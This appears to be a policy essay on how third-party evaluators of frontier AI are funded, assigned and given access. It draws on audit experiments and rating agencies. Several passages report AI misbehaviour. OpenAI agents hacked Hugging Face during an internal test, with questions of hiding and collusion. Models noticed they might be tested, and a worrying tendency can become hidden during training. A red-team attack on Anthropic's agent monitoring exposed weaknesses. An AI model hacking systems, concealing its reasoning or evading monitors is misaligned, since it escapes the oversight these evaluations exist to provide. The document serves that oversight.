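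A shared outlook between evaluators and developers is the hardest influence to see. Beth Barnes worked at OpenAI and DeepMind before founding METR, as Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* recounts. People who trained at the same few companies tend to agree on which risks are serious and which practices are normal. They also know where to look for problems, and someone who left a developer in alarm may judge it more harshly than an outsider would. Payment rules can do little about this, so the best protection is to have more than one evaluator, with staff from different backgrounds.

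### What an adverse report can cost

Take an invented evaluator with a $450,000 contract. It normally has a 90% chance of renewal, but an adverse report cuts the chance to 50%. The expected loss from publishing that report is

(0.90 − 0.50) × $450,000 = $180,000

Now suppose that an outside body re-examines one report in ten, always spots a softened one and fines the evaluator. Softening stops paying only if

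0.10 × fine > $180,000, so fine > $1.8 million

That is four times the value of the contract. If the second look exposes softening only half the time, the fine has to exceed $3.6 million. The calculation also counts only one renewal. If the evaluator would have a 90% chance of keeping the client at each later renewal, an adverse report loses the evaluator four future contracts on average, worth $1.8 million, and the fine has to exceed $18 million.

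Other assumptions give a lower figure. An evaluator that keeps a fifth of its fee as profit, and can move its staff to other work, loses only $36,000 from the one renewal, so a fine of $360,000 would be enough. Conscience and concern for reputation also lower the fine needed. Still, actual penalties can be small. Scholl, in *Don’t let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, gives the fine for the accountants of FTX, the failed cryptocurrency exchange, as $745,000, less than half of what this modest contract would need under the first set of assumptions.

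A small nonprofit couldn't pay a $1.8 million penalty, so it makes more sense to eliminate the $180,000 it would lose by giving an adverse report. If the developer has no say in who gets the next contract, an adverse report doesn't cost the evaluator any business, and a modest penalty is enough to keep it honest. Researchers have tried this on a large scale with audits of polluting factories.

### The Gujarat experiment

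Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required factories with a high potential to pollute to submit a yearly audit. The factory hires and pays the auditor. The safeguards were strict on paper: the regulator recertified audit teams every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and an auditor could lose its licence for a false report.

Few people believed the audits. Auditors and factories told researchers that a report could cost as little as 10,000 to 15,000 rupees, or $200 to $300. Taking and analysing the samples properly cost about 40,000 rupees at a typical textile plant, so some auditors were evidently not taking them.

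Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, changed the audit system for two years with the regulator's help. Their sample was all 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat that had to submit this kind of audit. They randomly assigned 233 plants to a new four-part set of rules and left the other 240 under the old rules.

1. **Random assignment.** The researchers drew an auditor for each plant, and the plant had to use it.
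2. **Central payment.** A common pool paid every auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, against the 24,000 or so that plants under the old rules reported paying. The fee covered the average cost of the work and left a small margin.
3. **Back-checks.** Staff from independent engineering colleges turned up unannounced and repeated a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew the odds.
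4. **Accuracy pay.** In the second year, the half of auditors whose readings came closest to the back-checks got 52,500 rupees per audit. The least accurate quarter got 35,000 and the quarter above them got 40,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

Towards the end, the colleges also made surprise visits to back-check a sample of plants under the old rules. Auditors had reported that 7% of these plants exceeded the legal limit for dust and soot from boilers, but the back-checks found that 59% did. The auditors had picked numbers that would pass without standing out, and nearly three quarters of their readings fell between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with only 19% of the back-check readings.

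Across all pollutants, about 29% of readings under the old system were false passes. The new rules cut that share by roughly 80%, to about 5%. Some misreporting continued, since 39% of the new auditors' dust readings still fell just under the limit, compared with 14% of back-checks.

The most telling result comes from the 15 audit firms that worked under both systems at once in the second year. The researchers found that the same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant under the new rules, so the improvement didn't come from hiring better people.

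Factories also polluted less under the new rules. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than that of the other plants. Most of the fall was in water pollution, and air pollution showed no clear change. The dirtiest plants made most of the cuts, so the share of readings within the limit hardly rose. They had the most reason to, because the regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in fewer than 10% of cases where a plant was slightly over the limit, but in more than 70% where pollution was over ten times the limit. This evidence is less solid than the evidence about honesty, because a few very dirty plants under the old rules account for some of the gap. Capping the most extreme readings shrinks the gap to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

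Duflo and colleagues tested the four changes as a package, so they can't say how much each contributed. They argue that the changes depend on one another. If nobody checked their work, auditors could take a higher fee and report as before. Back-checks would do little if a reputation for leniency still attracted clients, and random assignment would fail if the fee didn't cover the cost of measuring. There is some separate evidence that paying for accuracy helps, because the pollution auditors reported jumped just as the bonus began, but that comparison wasn't randomised.

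The researchers tentatively estimate that the reform cost about $1,300 per plant and brought benefits of $7,300. In 2015 the regulator issued guidelines requiring random assignment, according to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*.

### What carries over to AI

Evaluators are probably honest people who care about safety, but the Gujarat result weakens this common defence of current practice. The same audit firms reported differently under different rules, and existing safeguards, including rotation and the threat of losing a licence, had not prevented false reports while factories chose their auditors.

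It also suggests two warning signs. The first is a price below the cost of doing the work properly, which in AI would be a fee too low or a deadline too short for the testing the report describes. The second is many results just on the safe side of a threshold. One model landing there means little, but readers should question the results if a developer's models keep landing there across tests.

Back-checks would be easier for AI than for factories in one respect, because a saved checkpoint stays the same while a factory's emissions change from day to day. A second team could therefore test exactly what the first one tested. An evaluator could also buy an ordinary customer account without telling the developer and compare the model on sale with the one the developer supplied.

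Paying evaluators for accuracy would work badly for AI, because there is no agreed instrument for measuring how dangerous a model is. Two competent laboratories should get similar readings from the same chimney, but two competent AI evaluators may get very different scores for the same model because one is better at eliciting its capabilities. If pay depended on matching a second team's results, an evaluator who found a danger that the second team had missed would lose money. A bonus could safely reward narrower things, such as whether the evaluator's logs and code reproduce the numbers in its report.

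The market is different too. In the experiment's first year, 42 audit firms did a standard job that took about a day per visit. Brundage and colleagues estimated in January 2026 that the organisations specialising in evaluating the most capable AI had only a few hundred full-time staff in total. A lottery among all of these organisations would sometimes send experts on deception to judge a biological risk. A lottery among the two or three qualified for a given job would work better, though it would give less protection because the developer could guess who might come.

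The improvement is unlikely to be as large for AI evaluations either. Gujarat's auditors were making numbers up, and there is no evidence that AI evaluators do so. Any bias would more likely be in what they emphasize and what they choose not to investigate, which a back-check catches less often. And pollution fell because the regulator could shut off a factory's power, whereas an accurate report on an AI model may change nothing if nobody has to act on it.

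### The credit-rating agencies

Credit-rating agencies are a closer match in some ways, since they make difficult judgements about complicated products for large clients. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks bundled loans into securities and paid an agency to rate them. Scholl writes that if one agency wouldn't give the top rating, the bank went to a more compliant competitor. The agencies gave ratings that bore little relation to the risk, even though the government had certified them and they had famous names to protect.

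Duflo and colleagues cite two studies that offer more than anecdotal evidence. Griffin and Tang (2011) studied one rating agency's ratings of collateralised debt obligations, which are securities backed by pools of debt. The agency's internal surveillance team judged these securities more accurately than the team that dealt with clients, and the gap in accuracy between the two teams predicted later downgrades. Strobl and Xia (2011) compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the agency paid by the companies plausibly had more business at stake.

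Neither study was an experiment, and companies that give an agency a lot of business may differ from others in ways that affect their ratings. But the pattern fits the renewal example, and it appeared in a field where everyone involved could claim to be exercising professional judgement. Scholl adds that an agency that refused a top rating lost market share at once, whereas the penalties for generous ratings came years later and never threatened the agency's survival.

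Shopping for a rating, like picking the best of several test runs, can hide a real danger even when every evaluator is honest. Suppose three AI evaluators, working independently, each have a 30% chance of missing a real danger. A developer that tries them one after another and publishes the first clean report will get such a report about 66% of the time (1 − 0.7³). Developers should therefore disclose every evaluator they hired or approached for a model, including those they dropped and those that turned the work down.

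### Who pays for AI evaluations now

The best-known dispute over hidden funding concerns FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems that the research nonprofit Epoch AI announced in November 2024. The next month, OpenAI reported a score of just over 25% for its o3 model, when Epoch was reporting less than 2% for models such as GPT-4 and Gemini (Fortune, 2025). Around the same time, Epoch disclosed that OpenAI had supported the benchmark, but didn't yet explain what OpenAI had received in return for its money.

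Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* later disclosed that OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them. OpenAI could see the problems and their solutions, except for the solutions to a set of 50, which Epoch would withhold. Under the contract, Epoch needed OpenAI's permission to name it publicly, and received that permission only shortly before the o3 announcement. The contract did allow Epoch to tell the mathematicians who wrote the problems that an AI company was paying, but many of them didn't know. After a contractor complained in a post on the forum LessWrong, *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, Epoch's associate director Tamay Besiroglu replied there that Epoch had made a mistake.

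Besiroglu also said Epoch could verify results independently using a set of problems OpenAI hadn't seen. That reassurance was overstated, because Epoch was still developing the set and OpenAI was due to receive the questions, though not the answers. The Decoder reported that Epoch's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, believed OpenAI's score was accurate but said Epoch couldn't vouch for it until it had tested o3 on the held-back problems.

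None of this shows that the score was wrong. The harm was that readers took FrontierMath for an independent test when the company with the record score owned the questions. The mathematicians also lost the chance to decide whether to work for OpenAI. Epoch promised to tell future contributors about industry funding and data access before they take part, and to disclose both publicly. That is a good response, and doing it from the start would have taken almost no effort.

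Epoch AI depends mainly on donors. Its *Funders* page lists $22.7 million from the grant-maker Coefficient Giving in October 2026, after $8.5 million in April 2025. Grants this large free an evaluator from depending on its customers, but they would be hard to replace if the donor's priorities changed.

METR accepts no money from AI companies. Its funding comes from donations by foundations and individuals, plus a small contract with the European AI Office. It now also refuses donations from employees of the leading AI companies. Its founder, posting as elizabethbarnes, had earlier said that METR was open to such donations as long as they didn't come from senior decision-makers and made up less than half of its funding. METR does use large amounts of free computing on the companies' models, which it has disclosed as a conflict of interest.

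METR got its first institutional-scale funding through The Audacious Project, a group of philanthropists. In 2024 the group committed about $38 million to a joint project by METR and the research institute RAND (RAND, 2024). METR now also lists Schmidt Sciences, the Pew Charitable Trusts and the UK AI Security Institute among its supporters. But Barnes said in September that METR was struggling to hire enough researchers, according to Business Standard.

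Apollo Research, by contrast, generally asks the companies whose models it evaluates for a fair market fee, because it believes evaluators should be properly paid and the field should become more like older auditing industries. It refuses any fee that depends on the result, takes no separate grants or investments from companies it evaluates, and doesn't let staff work on evaluations of companies in which they have a financial interest.

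Both policies are defensible. METR's removes the fear of losing a fee, but leaves charities paying to check some of the world's richest companies. Apollo's rightly makes developers pay, but leaves Apollo dependent on them to renew its contracts. Both evaluators still need the developers' permission for access.

Large commercial firms have now entered the market. Anthropic's arrangement with Accenture includes building a full evaluation practice, and Kalkar and colleagues cite it as an example of work that a developer commissions and pays for. A firm of Accenture's size could lose one evaluation contract with little harm, which is an advantage over a small nonprofit, but the partner who runs the account might be more reluctant to lose it. A consulting firm may also have other business with the developer at stake, such as advising it or installing its models for customers. Koivula and Tlaie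 recall that Arthur Andersen earned millions in consulting fees from Enron while auditing its accounts, and ignored signs of fraud. Anthropic and Accenture should therefore publish the evaluation fee and the value of any other business between them.

According to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), OpenAI was still finalising contracts with outside assessors in October 2026, and the question of who should fund evaluators remained open.

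### Comparing the remedies

The six main proposals deal with different incentives, and some of them sound stronger than they are.

| Remedy | Incentive it removes or weakens | Incentives it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure of fees, shares and free access | None directly, though readers can allow for them | All of them |
| Cap on the share of revenue from one developer | Fear that losing one client will sink the evaluator | Access, equity, future jobs, donors' priorities, shared outlook, and some wish to keep the client |
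| Cooling-off period before changing sides | The prospect of a job soon after the report | Repeat business, access, equity, donors' priorities, shared outlook |
| Voluntary pooled fund | Dependence on a fee from one developer | Developers' joint power to stop paying, plus access, equity, jobs and outlook |
| Compulsory levy | Developers' power to stop paying | Repeat business if the developer still chooses, plus access, equity, jobs and outlook |
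| Assignment by a third party | The need to please the developer to win the next job | Access unless the developer must grant it, equity, jobs, outlook, and a new wish to please whoever assigns |

Disclosure is easy and should happen everywhere. It would have prevented most of the trouble over FrontierMath. But a reader who learns that an evaluator received $450,000 cannot tell how much the payment softened the report.

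If an evaluator could get no more than 15% of its revenue from any one developer, an evaluator funded entirely by developers' fees would need at least seven clients, but only six companies signed the September pledge to use outside evaluators. Small specialists would have to find donors or other customers, while a giant consulting firm would comply without changing anything. A cap therefore favours large firms, which aren't necessarily more independent.

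Brundage and colleagues want cooling-off periods both for people who leave a developer to audit it and for auditors who leave to join a developer. There is a strong case for applying them to whoever leads an evaluation and signs the report, but applying them to every junior engineer would shrink a workforce that is already too small. Cooling-off periods also don't address shares that staff hold in a developer, so evaluators need a separate rule that staff either sell those shares or don't work on that developer's evaluation.

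Rotating auditors, as Koivula and Tlaie recommend, does little by itself. Gujarat limited auditors to three years in a row with the same plant, but a reputation for leniency was still their best way to get hired by another plant.

Pooling the companies' money is more promising. Koivula and Tlaie propose that each leading company pay 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI into a common fund, which would choose and pay the evaluators. Based on 2025 spending, they estimate that each company would pay $10 million to $50 million. Even $10 million would pay for 22 contracts like the one in the renewal example. But companies can leave the fund. Kalkar and colleagues give the example of Meta's Oversight Board, which hears appeals against the company's content decisions. Meta put $130 million into an irrevocable trust for the board, but the board still relies on Meta for more money.

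A levy prevents developers from opting out of paying for evaluations. American drug companies have paid fees since 1992 that fund the government's review of their medicines, and public companies must pay for the board that oversees their auditors. Kalkar and colleagues use both as models. Both are good precedents for collecting money but weaker ones for choosing evaluators, because the drug fees pay for a government agency's own reviewers and public companies still hire their own auditors. In 2013, Duflo and colleagues wrote that the audited party hired the auditor directly in every market they knew of.

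A regulator can choose the evaluator even if the developer pays. In Britain, the Financial Conduct Authority can require a financial firm to undergo an outside review and can appoint the reviewer itself, with the firm paying for the review. A government could do the same for AI without first setting up a fund to pay evaluators.

Kalkar and colleagues offer the most detailed plan for combining a levy with assignment. One body would decide which evaluators are qualified. A separately governed administrator would collect the money, pick the evaluator and pay it as the work reached agreed stages. A developer could object that the evaluator had a conflict of interest or lacked the skills, but couldn't choose a replacement. Evaluators would earn no more for a favourable result or for finding extra failures. The administrator would also keep a reserve for repeating tests, and neither the companies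 nor the original evaluator could veto its use. Kalkar and colleagues work in AI evaluation, the field that would receive the money, but their safeguards are sensible.

Scholl objects that random assignment would destroy competition. An evaluator that gets the same work however good its tests are has little reason to develop better ones. This is a fair criticism of a pure lottery, but it applies less to the plan from Kalkar and colleagues, in which the administrator compares proposals on technical quality before looking at price and considers how well each evaluator's past work held up. Evaluators would still compete for the approval of an administrator who wants an accurate answer. The drawbacks are slower contracting, which Stein and colleagues count against publicly appointed auditors, and some risk that politicians will influence the administrator.

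Assignments should also last longer than a single test. Duflo and colleagues suggest terms of more than a year where an auditor needs time to learn a client's business. Evaluators also need time to learn an AI developer's systems. A fixed term of perhaps three years, which the developer can't end because of a bad report, would give them that time.

For evaluations that decide whether a model gets released, the best arrangement is a compulsory levy on developers, a third party that assigns qualified evaluators, and random repeat tests. The Gujarat experiment supports third-party assignment and repeat tests as part of a package, and the levy prevents developers from underfunding the system. For early research and informal advice, disclosure and a ban on fees that depend on the result are enough.

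An assigned evaluator also needs a right of access. Without one, even all these measures together fail if a developer refuses to let the evaluator in or gives it very little to work with. METR takes no money from AI companies but still has a reason to stay on good terms with them, because it depends on them for access.

Developers can start without a law. Anthropic has endorsed the idea of pooled money, according to Jefferson Public Radio. Anthropic could now put its evaluation budget for the next three years into a trust, let trustees with no stake in the company choose the evaluators, and give up the right to take the money back.

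## Giving evaluators enough access and time

Even an evaluator with no reason to please the developer can get the answer wrong if it has too little access or time. Before METR became a separate organisation, its staff tested OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude without the access they needed for a proper evaluation. METR later objected to anyone calling that work an audit. *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role* explains that the staff had also signed non-disclosure agreements, so they had neither a right nor a duty to tell outsiders what they found, and that nobody had formally agreed that their findings would affect the release.

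### What each degree of access can support

A developer can give an evaluator anything from an ordinary customer account to a desk in its office. Each higher level of access lets evaluators support claims that the level below can't.

| Access | Claims it can support | Claims it can't support |
|---|---|---|
| Public product | What customers get today, with all refusals and filters | Anything about the model before release, or about skills that refusals hide |
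| Early interface access | How the supplied version behaves with its safeguards on | That customers will get the same version, or that the company uses it safely in-house |
| Version without safeguards | What the model could do for someone who got past its protections | How well those protections work |
| Model internals | How a trait developed during training, and what further training could bring out | Whether the company acts on such findings |
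| Internal documents and staff | Whether the company followed its own rules, and which results it left out | Whether its systems work as the documents describe |
| Embedded assessment | How monitoring and security work in daily use | That nobody hid anything, or that the findings will still hold next month |

Most outside evaluations so far have used early interface access, according to Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, a paper led by researchers at the policy institute GovAI. The evaluator sends prompts to an unreleased model over the internet and studies what comes back. This is enough to find a dangerous skill or a weak filter, but it can leave the two hopelessly mixed up. Suppose a model can complete 40% of a set of dangerous tasks and its filters stop 95% of attempts. The evaluator sees a success rate of

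0.40 × (1 − 0.95) = 0.02

A nearly harmless model with no filters would also score 2%. The evaluator can tell the two apart only by also testing a version without safeguards. METR and SecureBio, a group that assesses biological risks, have both tested such versions.

Access to a model's internals can include its weights (the numbers that training produces), its internal activity as it runs, and checkpoints saved during training. Checkpoints are useful because testing the finished model may not reveal how its behavior developed. During one stage of training OpenAI's o3, the share of cases in which the model's reasoning mentioned that it might be in a test rose from 2% to over 20%. Someone who tested only the final version would see the higher figure without knowing which part of training had caused it. Charnock and colleagues warn that a worrying tendency can also grow during training and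 then become hidden, because the model stops spelling out its reasoning or learns to phrase it innocently. Sharing checkpoints takes little extra work, since a developer can offer them through the same interface as a released model and evaluators can run tests while training continues.

When evaluators review a developer's internal records, who picks the records matters more than how many there are. Suppose one in 500 records of an AI agent's work contains serious misbehaviour. An evaluator who draws 300 records at random has about a 55% chance of finding none of it (0.998³⁰⁰), and needs to draw about 1,500 to reduce that chance to 5%. If the developer picks the records, even 10,000 clean ones don't guarantee that the rest are clean. An evaluator should therefore insist on drawing the sample, or at least on seeing the rule used to select it.

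Another weakness of documents is that they describe how a company meant its systems to work, as the Frontier Model Forum acknowledges in its 2025 report on outside assessments. Interviews help, because the people who run a safety system know where it falls short. Evaluators can also gather some of this information remotely. For a report on risks at several companies, METR got Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI to answer a detailed questionnaire about their models, their internal use of AI and how they monitor it, and learned things the companies hadn't published.

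More access doesn't necessarily make a conclusion more certain. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford and is one of Charnock's co-authors, told NPR that moving from testing a model to testing a whole system, and then several agents working together, adds new sources of variation to the result. An evaluator inside the company can ask better questions, but the answers may have wider margins of error.

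### The four AI Assurance Levels

Readers of an audit need a quick way to tell how deeply the auditor investigated. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, which differ mainly in how much the auditor has to accept from the company without verifying.

At level 1, the auditor relies heavily on information from the company and can draw conclusions mostly about one system. Such an audit can detect a failing safeguard or a dangerous skill that the company's staff missed. Brundage and colleagues regarded this level as the best practice as of January 2026. The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits* describes it as limited outside testing with restricted access to the models.

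At level 2, the auditor sees more non-public information, depends less on the company's statements and examines risks across the whole company. This is the first level at which an auditor can detect cherry-picked results. If a developer publishes only the lowest of five runs, an auditor can find the other four only with access to records that the company didn't choose to show.

At level 3, the auditor assumes even less and checks all relevant systems and procedures. Only level 4 could rule out serious deception, which The Decoder calls "treaty-grade" assurance. Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 for every developer of highly capable models and, soon, level 2 for the leading ones. They think levels 3 and 4 need more research before anyone can carry them out.

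They don't think one long visit is enough, because a conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks as a company changes its models and software. They want periodic deep reviews of governance and other things that change slowly, extra reviews after major releases or incidents, and automated monitoring of whatever changes fastest. Each finding would lapse once its assumptions no longer held.

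If each evaluator costs $500,000 a year including overheads, or $2,000 per working day, one person checking one system for three weeks, a modest level 1 job, would cost roughly $30,000. Five people working all year, a plausible team for level 2 at a large developer, would cost roughly $2.5 million. Computing can cost far more than people. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, estimate that they used about $400,000 of model credits in six days at OpenAI, while their time would have cost $36,000 at the rate assumed here. At that pace, a team would use nearly $17 million of credits in 250 working days. The OpenAI investigation was an emergency, though, and routine work should need much less. Any figure for levels 3 and 4 would be a guess, since nobody yet knows how to do them.

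### Inside Anthropic and OpenAI

In March 2026, METR carried out the first embedded assessment of a leading developer's internal systems. One METR employee spent three weeks at Anthropic attacking part of the system that monitors the company's own AI agents. The assessment was a one-off pilot, and the two organizations only tentatively planned a follow-up.

The pilot uncovered several weaknesses that Anthropic hadn't known about, and the company fixed one of them within 24 hours. According to Charnock and colleagues, METR thought that some of the weaknesses would have been very hard to spot without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. This is the best evidence so far that embedded access reveals weaknesses that remote testing would miss, but it comes from one visit by one person, and METR is assessing the value of its own work.

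The pilot covered only a subset of the monitoring systems. In its public report, METR doesn't mention any check on whether Anthropic's staff review and pass on the alerts properly, or say what it could have done if Anthropic had refused to fix a serious problem. The pilot therefore supports the claim that the systems it covered had certain holes in March, but not the claim that Anthropic's monitoring is sound.

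The next embedded assessment followed a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's models, during an internal test, hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. On July 29, OpenAI agreed to an independent investigation by METR employees Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra and Redwood Research's chief scientist, Ryan Greenblatt. They published their findings on August 26. They took no payment, though OpenAI gave them free use of a model for their analysis.

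The agreement listed seven questions, including one that OpenAI had added. They covered which models took part, what instructions the models had received, what the models did and why, whether they hid it or worked together, and whether the nature of the test contributed. OpenAI set the dates, June 26 to July 13, and nearly all the data came from the final week. The investigators couldn't examine related behaviour in training, which went back to May, or events after July 13. The quality of OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation and its planned fixes were also out of scope.

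OpenAI supplied about 1,300 full records of agents' work, and nine of its researchers answered questions in some depth. The investigators could ask for more data, and sometimes got it, but they couldn't search OpenAI's systems themselves. They also couldn't run the main model involved, which OpenAI said was unavailable to its own researchers too. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* lists what METR had called for in July, including the ability to run every model involved, recreate the behaviour in similar situations and search the training data for earlier cases. Without these, the investigators could describe what had happened but not measure how likely it was to happen again.

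At first, the investigators worked with about 285 records that OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of the break-in. They later got 1,196 from a simpler search meant to catch every agent that had used the agents' main communication channel. To check this larger set, they took 100 of the agents' messages at random and looked for each sender's record. They concluded that their records covered well over 95% of the relevant messages. Other evaluators should copy this check, because it tests a developer's selection without requiring access to everything.

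The investigators didn't have time to read all 1,300 records, many of them millions of tokens long, so they gave most of the reading to AI agents. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that the agents made mistakes that went unnoticed for some time, and say they can't rule out deliberate deception. Using an unrelated model for part of the analysis would have been a sensible precaution, if OpenAI could have arranged it securely.

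The investigators hadn't seen OpenAI's own report on the incident before publication, and verifying it wasn't part of their job. But OpenAI published its 37-page report on the same day as their 91-page one, as Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) noted, so anyone skimming the news might have taken the longer report as confirmation of the shorter one.

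### What the chief executives have promised

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to hosting outside evaluators with "ongoing access", including desks, company laptops and permissions similar to those of its internal risk-assessment staff. Sam Altman of OpenAI then promised independent evaluators access like an employee's. Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft expressed only general support, which commits them to little.

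These promises go well beyond the two early engagements, but they are easy to weaken. An "employee" could be a senior safety researcher or a new hire who can't open many of the company's files. In October, CNBC reported that it was still unclear how much access evaluators would get and whom they would report to. As a better benchmark, Charnock and colleagues suggest the access given to staff who do similar risk assessments or to senior alignment researchers, depending on the task. A company could publish a list of those employees' permissions, without naming the systems, and report any that it withholds from outside evaluators.

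There has been some progress since. In October, METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood had spent three weeks testing OpenAI's monitoring of its internal models. This was longer than the July investigation and wasn't a response to a public emergency, but it still fell short of continuous access.

### Time to test, and time to think

In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had given some staff and outside groups only days to evaluate its latest models, compared with months for earlier models. OpenAI replied that it had made its evaluations more efficient, partly through automation. Its head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, said the company had struck a good balance between speed and thoroughness. Later that month, METR said it had tested o3 in a relatively short time with only simple supporting software, and that more effort would probably have produced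 higher scores.

OpenAI was right that automation saves time. A computer can do overnight what would take a person weeks, and Wijk and colleagues say their investigation would have been completely infeasible in the time available without AI. But someone still has to work out what the results mean, and that hasn't sped up nearly as much. Wijk and colleagues' agents wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis, which often missed the most important findings.

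The same investigation shows how a short deadline can weaken a report. OpenAI and the investigators had planned two days on site, but problems with the data led OpenAI to invite the team back twice, for a total of six days. The investigators say that both return visits substantially deepened their understanding and led them to revise the report heavily. If OpenAI had held them to the original plan, the same investigators would have given the public a much poorer account. OpenAI deserves credit for the extra days, but evaluators shouldn't have to depend on a developer's invitation to get enough time.

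Evaluators also need enough computing to make good use of their time. On the AI Security Institute's hardest hacking test, the median run of GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours. An evaluator with five full days could fit in only seven such runs one after another, even if nothing broke, but could do 70 if allowed to run ten at once. An agreement that sets dates but doesn't specify usage limits can therefore leave evaluators unable to run enough tests in the time they have. OpenAI raised the investigators' limits for their second and third visits at their request, which Wijk and colleagues say helped a lot.

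The evaluation period should start when the evaluator has working access to the version the company plans to release. If the developer changes the model in a way that requires a new test, the evaluator should get extra time to make up for the time lost. A launch date shouldn't shorten the evaluation, although a developer can reasonably ask for a preliminary answer by a certain day as long as everyone labels it as preliminary.

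Charnock and colleagues compare three arrangements for embedded assessments. A fixed period is easy to budget for, but an evaluator who finds something odd on the last afternoon may not pursue it. A flexible period ends when the evaluator has answered the agreed questions, which improves the assessment but makes it harder to schedule. A continuous presence leaves no gaps and lets evaluators see whether repairs last. They recommend continuous assessment, with flexible visits as a stopgap, and point out that American nuclear plants each have at least two resident government inspectors.

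Charnock and colleagues make a strong case for continuous assessment, since developers' internal systems change so often. Continuous assessment also stops companies from inviting evaluators only when they expect good results. The drawback is that evaluators who share an office with a developer's staff for a year tend to befriend them, which could bias their findings. Charnock and colleagues propose that the evaluators' off-site coworkers review the findings periodically, which should help.

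The supply of evaluators is a harder limit. Placing five at each of the six companies that signed the September pledge would take 30 people, which could be around a tenth of everyone who worked at specialist evaluation organisations in early 2026. Money may be less of an obstacle for METR, the best-known group, which announced in August that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months. But continuous assessment at every company would leave fewer people to test models before release, so it makes sense to begin with the companies whose internal models are most capable.

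### Where the proposed terms conflict

Evaluators and developers have each set out what they think a proper engagement needs. The evaluators' main body is the AI Evaluator Forum, which Transluce's *AI Evaluator Forum* describes as a network of independent organisations working in the public interest. Its standard, AEF-1, requires sufficient access and resources. SecureBio, which helped write the standard, applies this requirement by testing an unreleased version of a model that is as close as possible to the one customers will get, with the same tools, reasoning settings and safeguards.

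Sufficient access depends on the claim an evaluator wants to make. An evaluator can judge a product by testing the version with its safeguards, but needs a version without them to find out what the model could do in their absence. An evaluator who wants to report on both needs both versions.

In September 2026, the forum published a letter on embedded assessments. Charnock and colleagues use it to derive conditions for evaluators, who must keep full editorial control, disclose and manage their conflicts of interest, and avoid both significant commercial ties to the developer and any payment that depends on the result. Anthropic's paid arrangement with Accenture is hard to reconcile with the condition on commercial ties. A fee for one evaluation may be acceptable, depending on how strictly one reads "significant". The forum should define the term with a number, such as a maximum share of the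 evaluator's income that can come from the developer.

OpenAI's playbook of May 2026 is mostly about doing an evaluation well, and its strict view of weak elicitation gives evaluators a good argument for more computing power. But as AI Glimpse notes, the playbook leaves specific decisions about transparency to evaluators and companies, so it helps very little when a company doesn't want the evaluation's limits disclosed.

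The sharpest conflict is between the Frontier Model Forum, a developers' group, and Charnock and colleagues. The forum says that an assessor should get "only the minimum information necessary", so the evaluator has to justify each request. It also says that developers should bring assessors in at the times and depths most likely to produce a meaningful result. Charnock and colleagues would grant access to relevant information by default, and a developer that refused a request would have to give the evaluator a specific reason.

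The developers' rule is sensible for model weights, because few evaluators need a copy and a stolen one can't be recovered. Access by default is much better for test logs, incident reports and records of decisions, because a developer can't know in advance which file will reveal a problem it hasn't noticed. The developer also has an obvious incentive to judge embarrassing files unnecessary. The two sides could agree on a short list of highly protected items and give evaluators access to everything else relevant to the evaluation.

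The developers' forum has a point that access should match the job. A specialist checking one biology test doesn't need to read the company's internal chat. Charnock and colleagues agree that access should follow the scope of the assessment, so part of the dispute is about who sets that scope. If the developer sets it as narrowly as OpenAI did in July, most of the important questions will fall outside it, even if evaluators get access by default within it.

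### Why developers hold back, and what can be done

Security is the developers' best reason for limiting access. A thief who got into an evaluator's computers might be able to steal a model or remove its protections. Evaluators are already targets. Earlier in 2026, attackers stole a METR access key for public models, and later probed its public-facing systems. METR believes they reached no sensitive information in either case, but a key to an unreleased model without safeguards would have been much more valuable to them.

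Security is one reason to have evaluators work on site. There they can use the company's computers in a locked room and leave their phones outside, and nothing sensitive has to be sent over the internet. The European Central Bank's inspectors work in lockable rooms at the banks they visit, with read-only access to the banks' systems.

Trade secrets are harder to protect, because evaluators can't forget what a developer's engineers tell them. Courts deal with a similar problem in patent disputes, where one side's experts read the other's source code on a guarded computer. Every visit is logged, and the experts can't take copies. Developers can also vet each evaluator and require a waiting period before they join a competitor. Some senior American bank examiners have to wait a year before taking paid work from a bank they supervised. With such a rule, an evaluator might be less of a risk than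 the developer's own engineers, who may be free to join a competitor at once.

These protections can go too far. If a company escort sits in on every interview, employees will be careful about what they say. They may be careful anyway, since two of the three people OpenAI dismissed in autumn 2026 believe they lost their jobs over their communication with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. A developer can also use vetting to keep out a critic. It should be able to object to a person on security grounds, but the evaluator should choose the replacement and report how many people the developer turned away.

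Giving evaluators access takes staff time, but the burden is manageable. Staff must set up accounts, answer questions and explain how the systems work. At OpenAI, researchers did this while they were still investigating the Hugging Face incident themselves. Standard contracts and a single contact person would reduce the work. Failing to give evaluators enough access can be more disruptive, as OpenAI has said that the incident slowed its model development and brought "great cost and delays" to its research.

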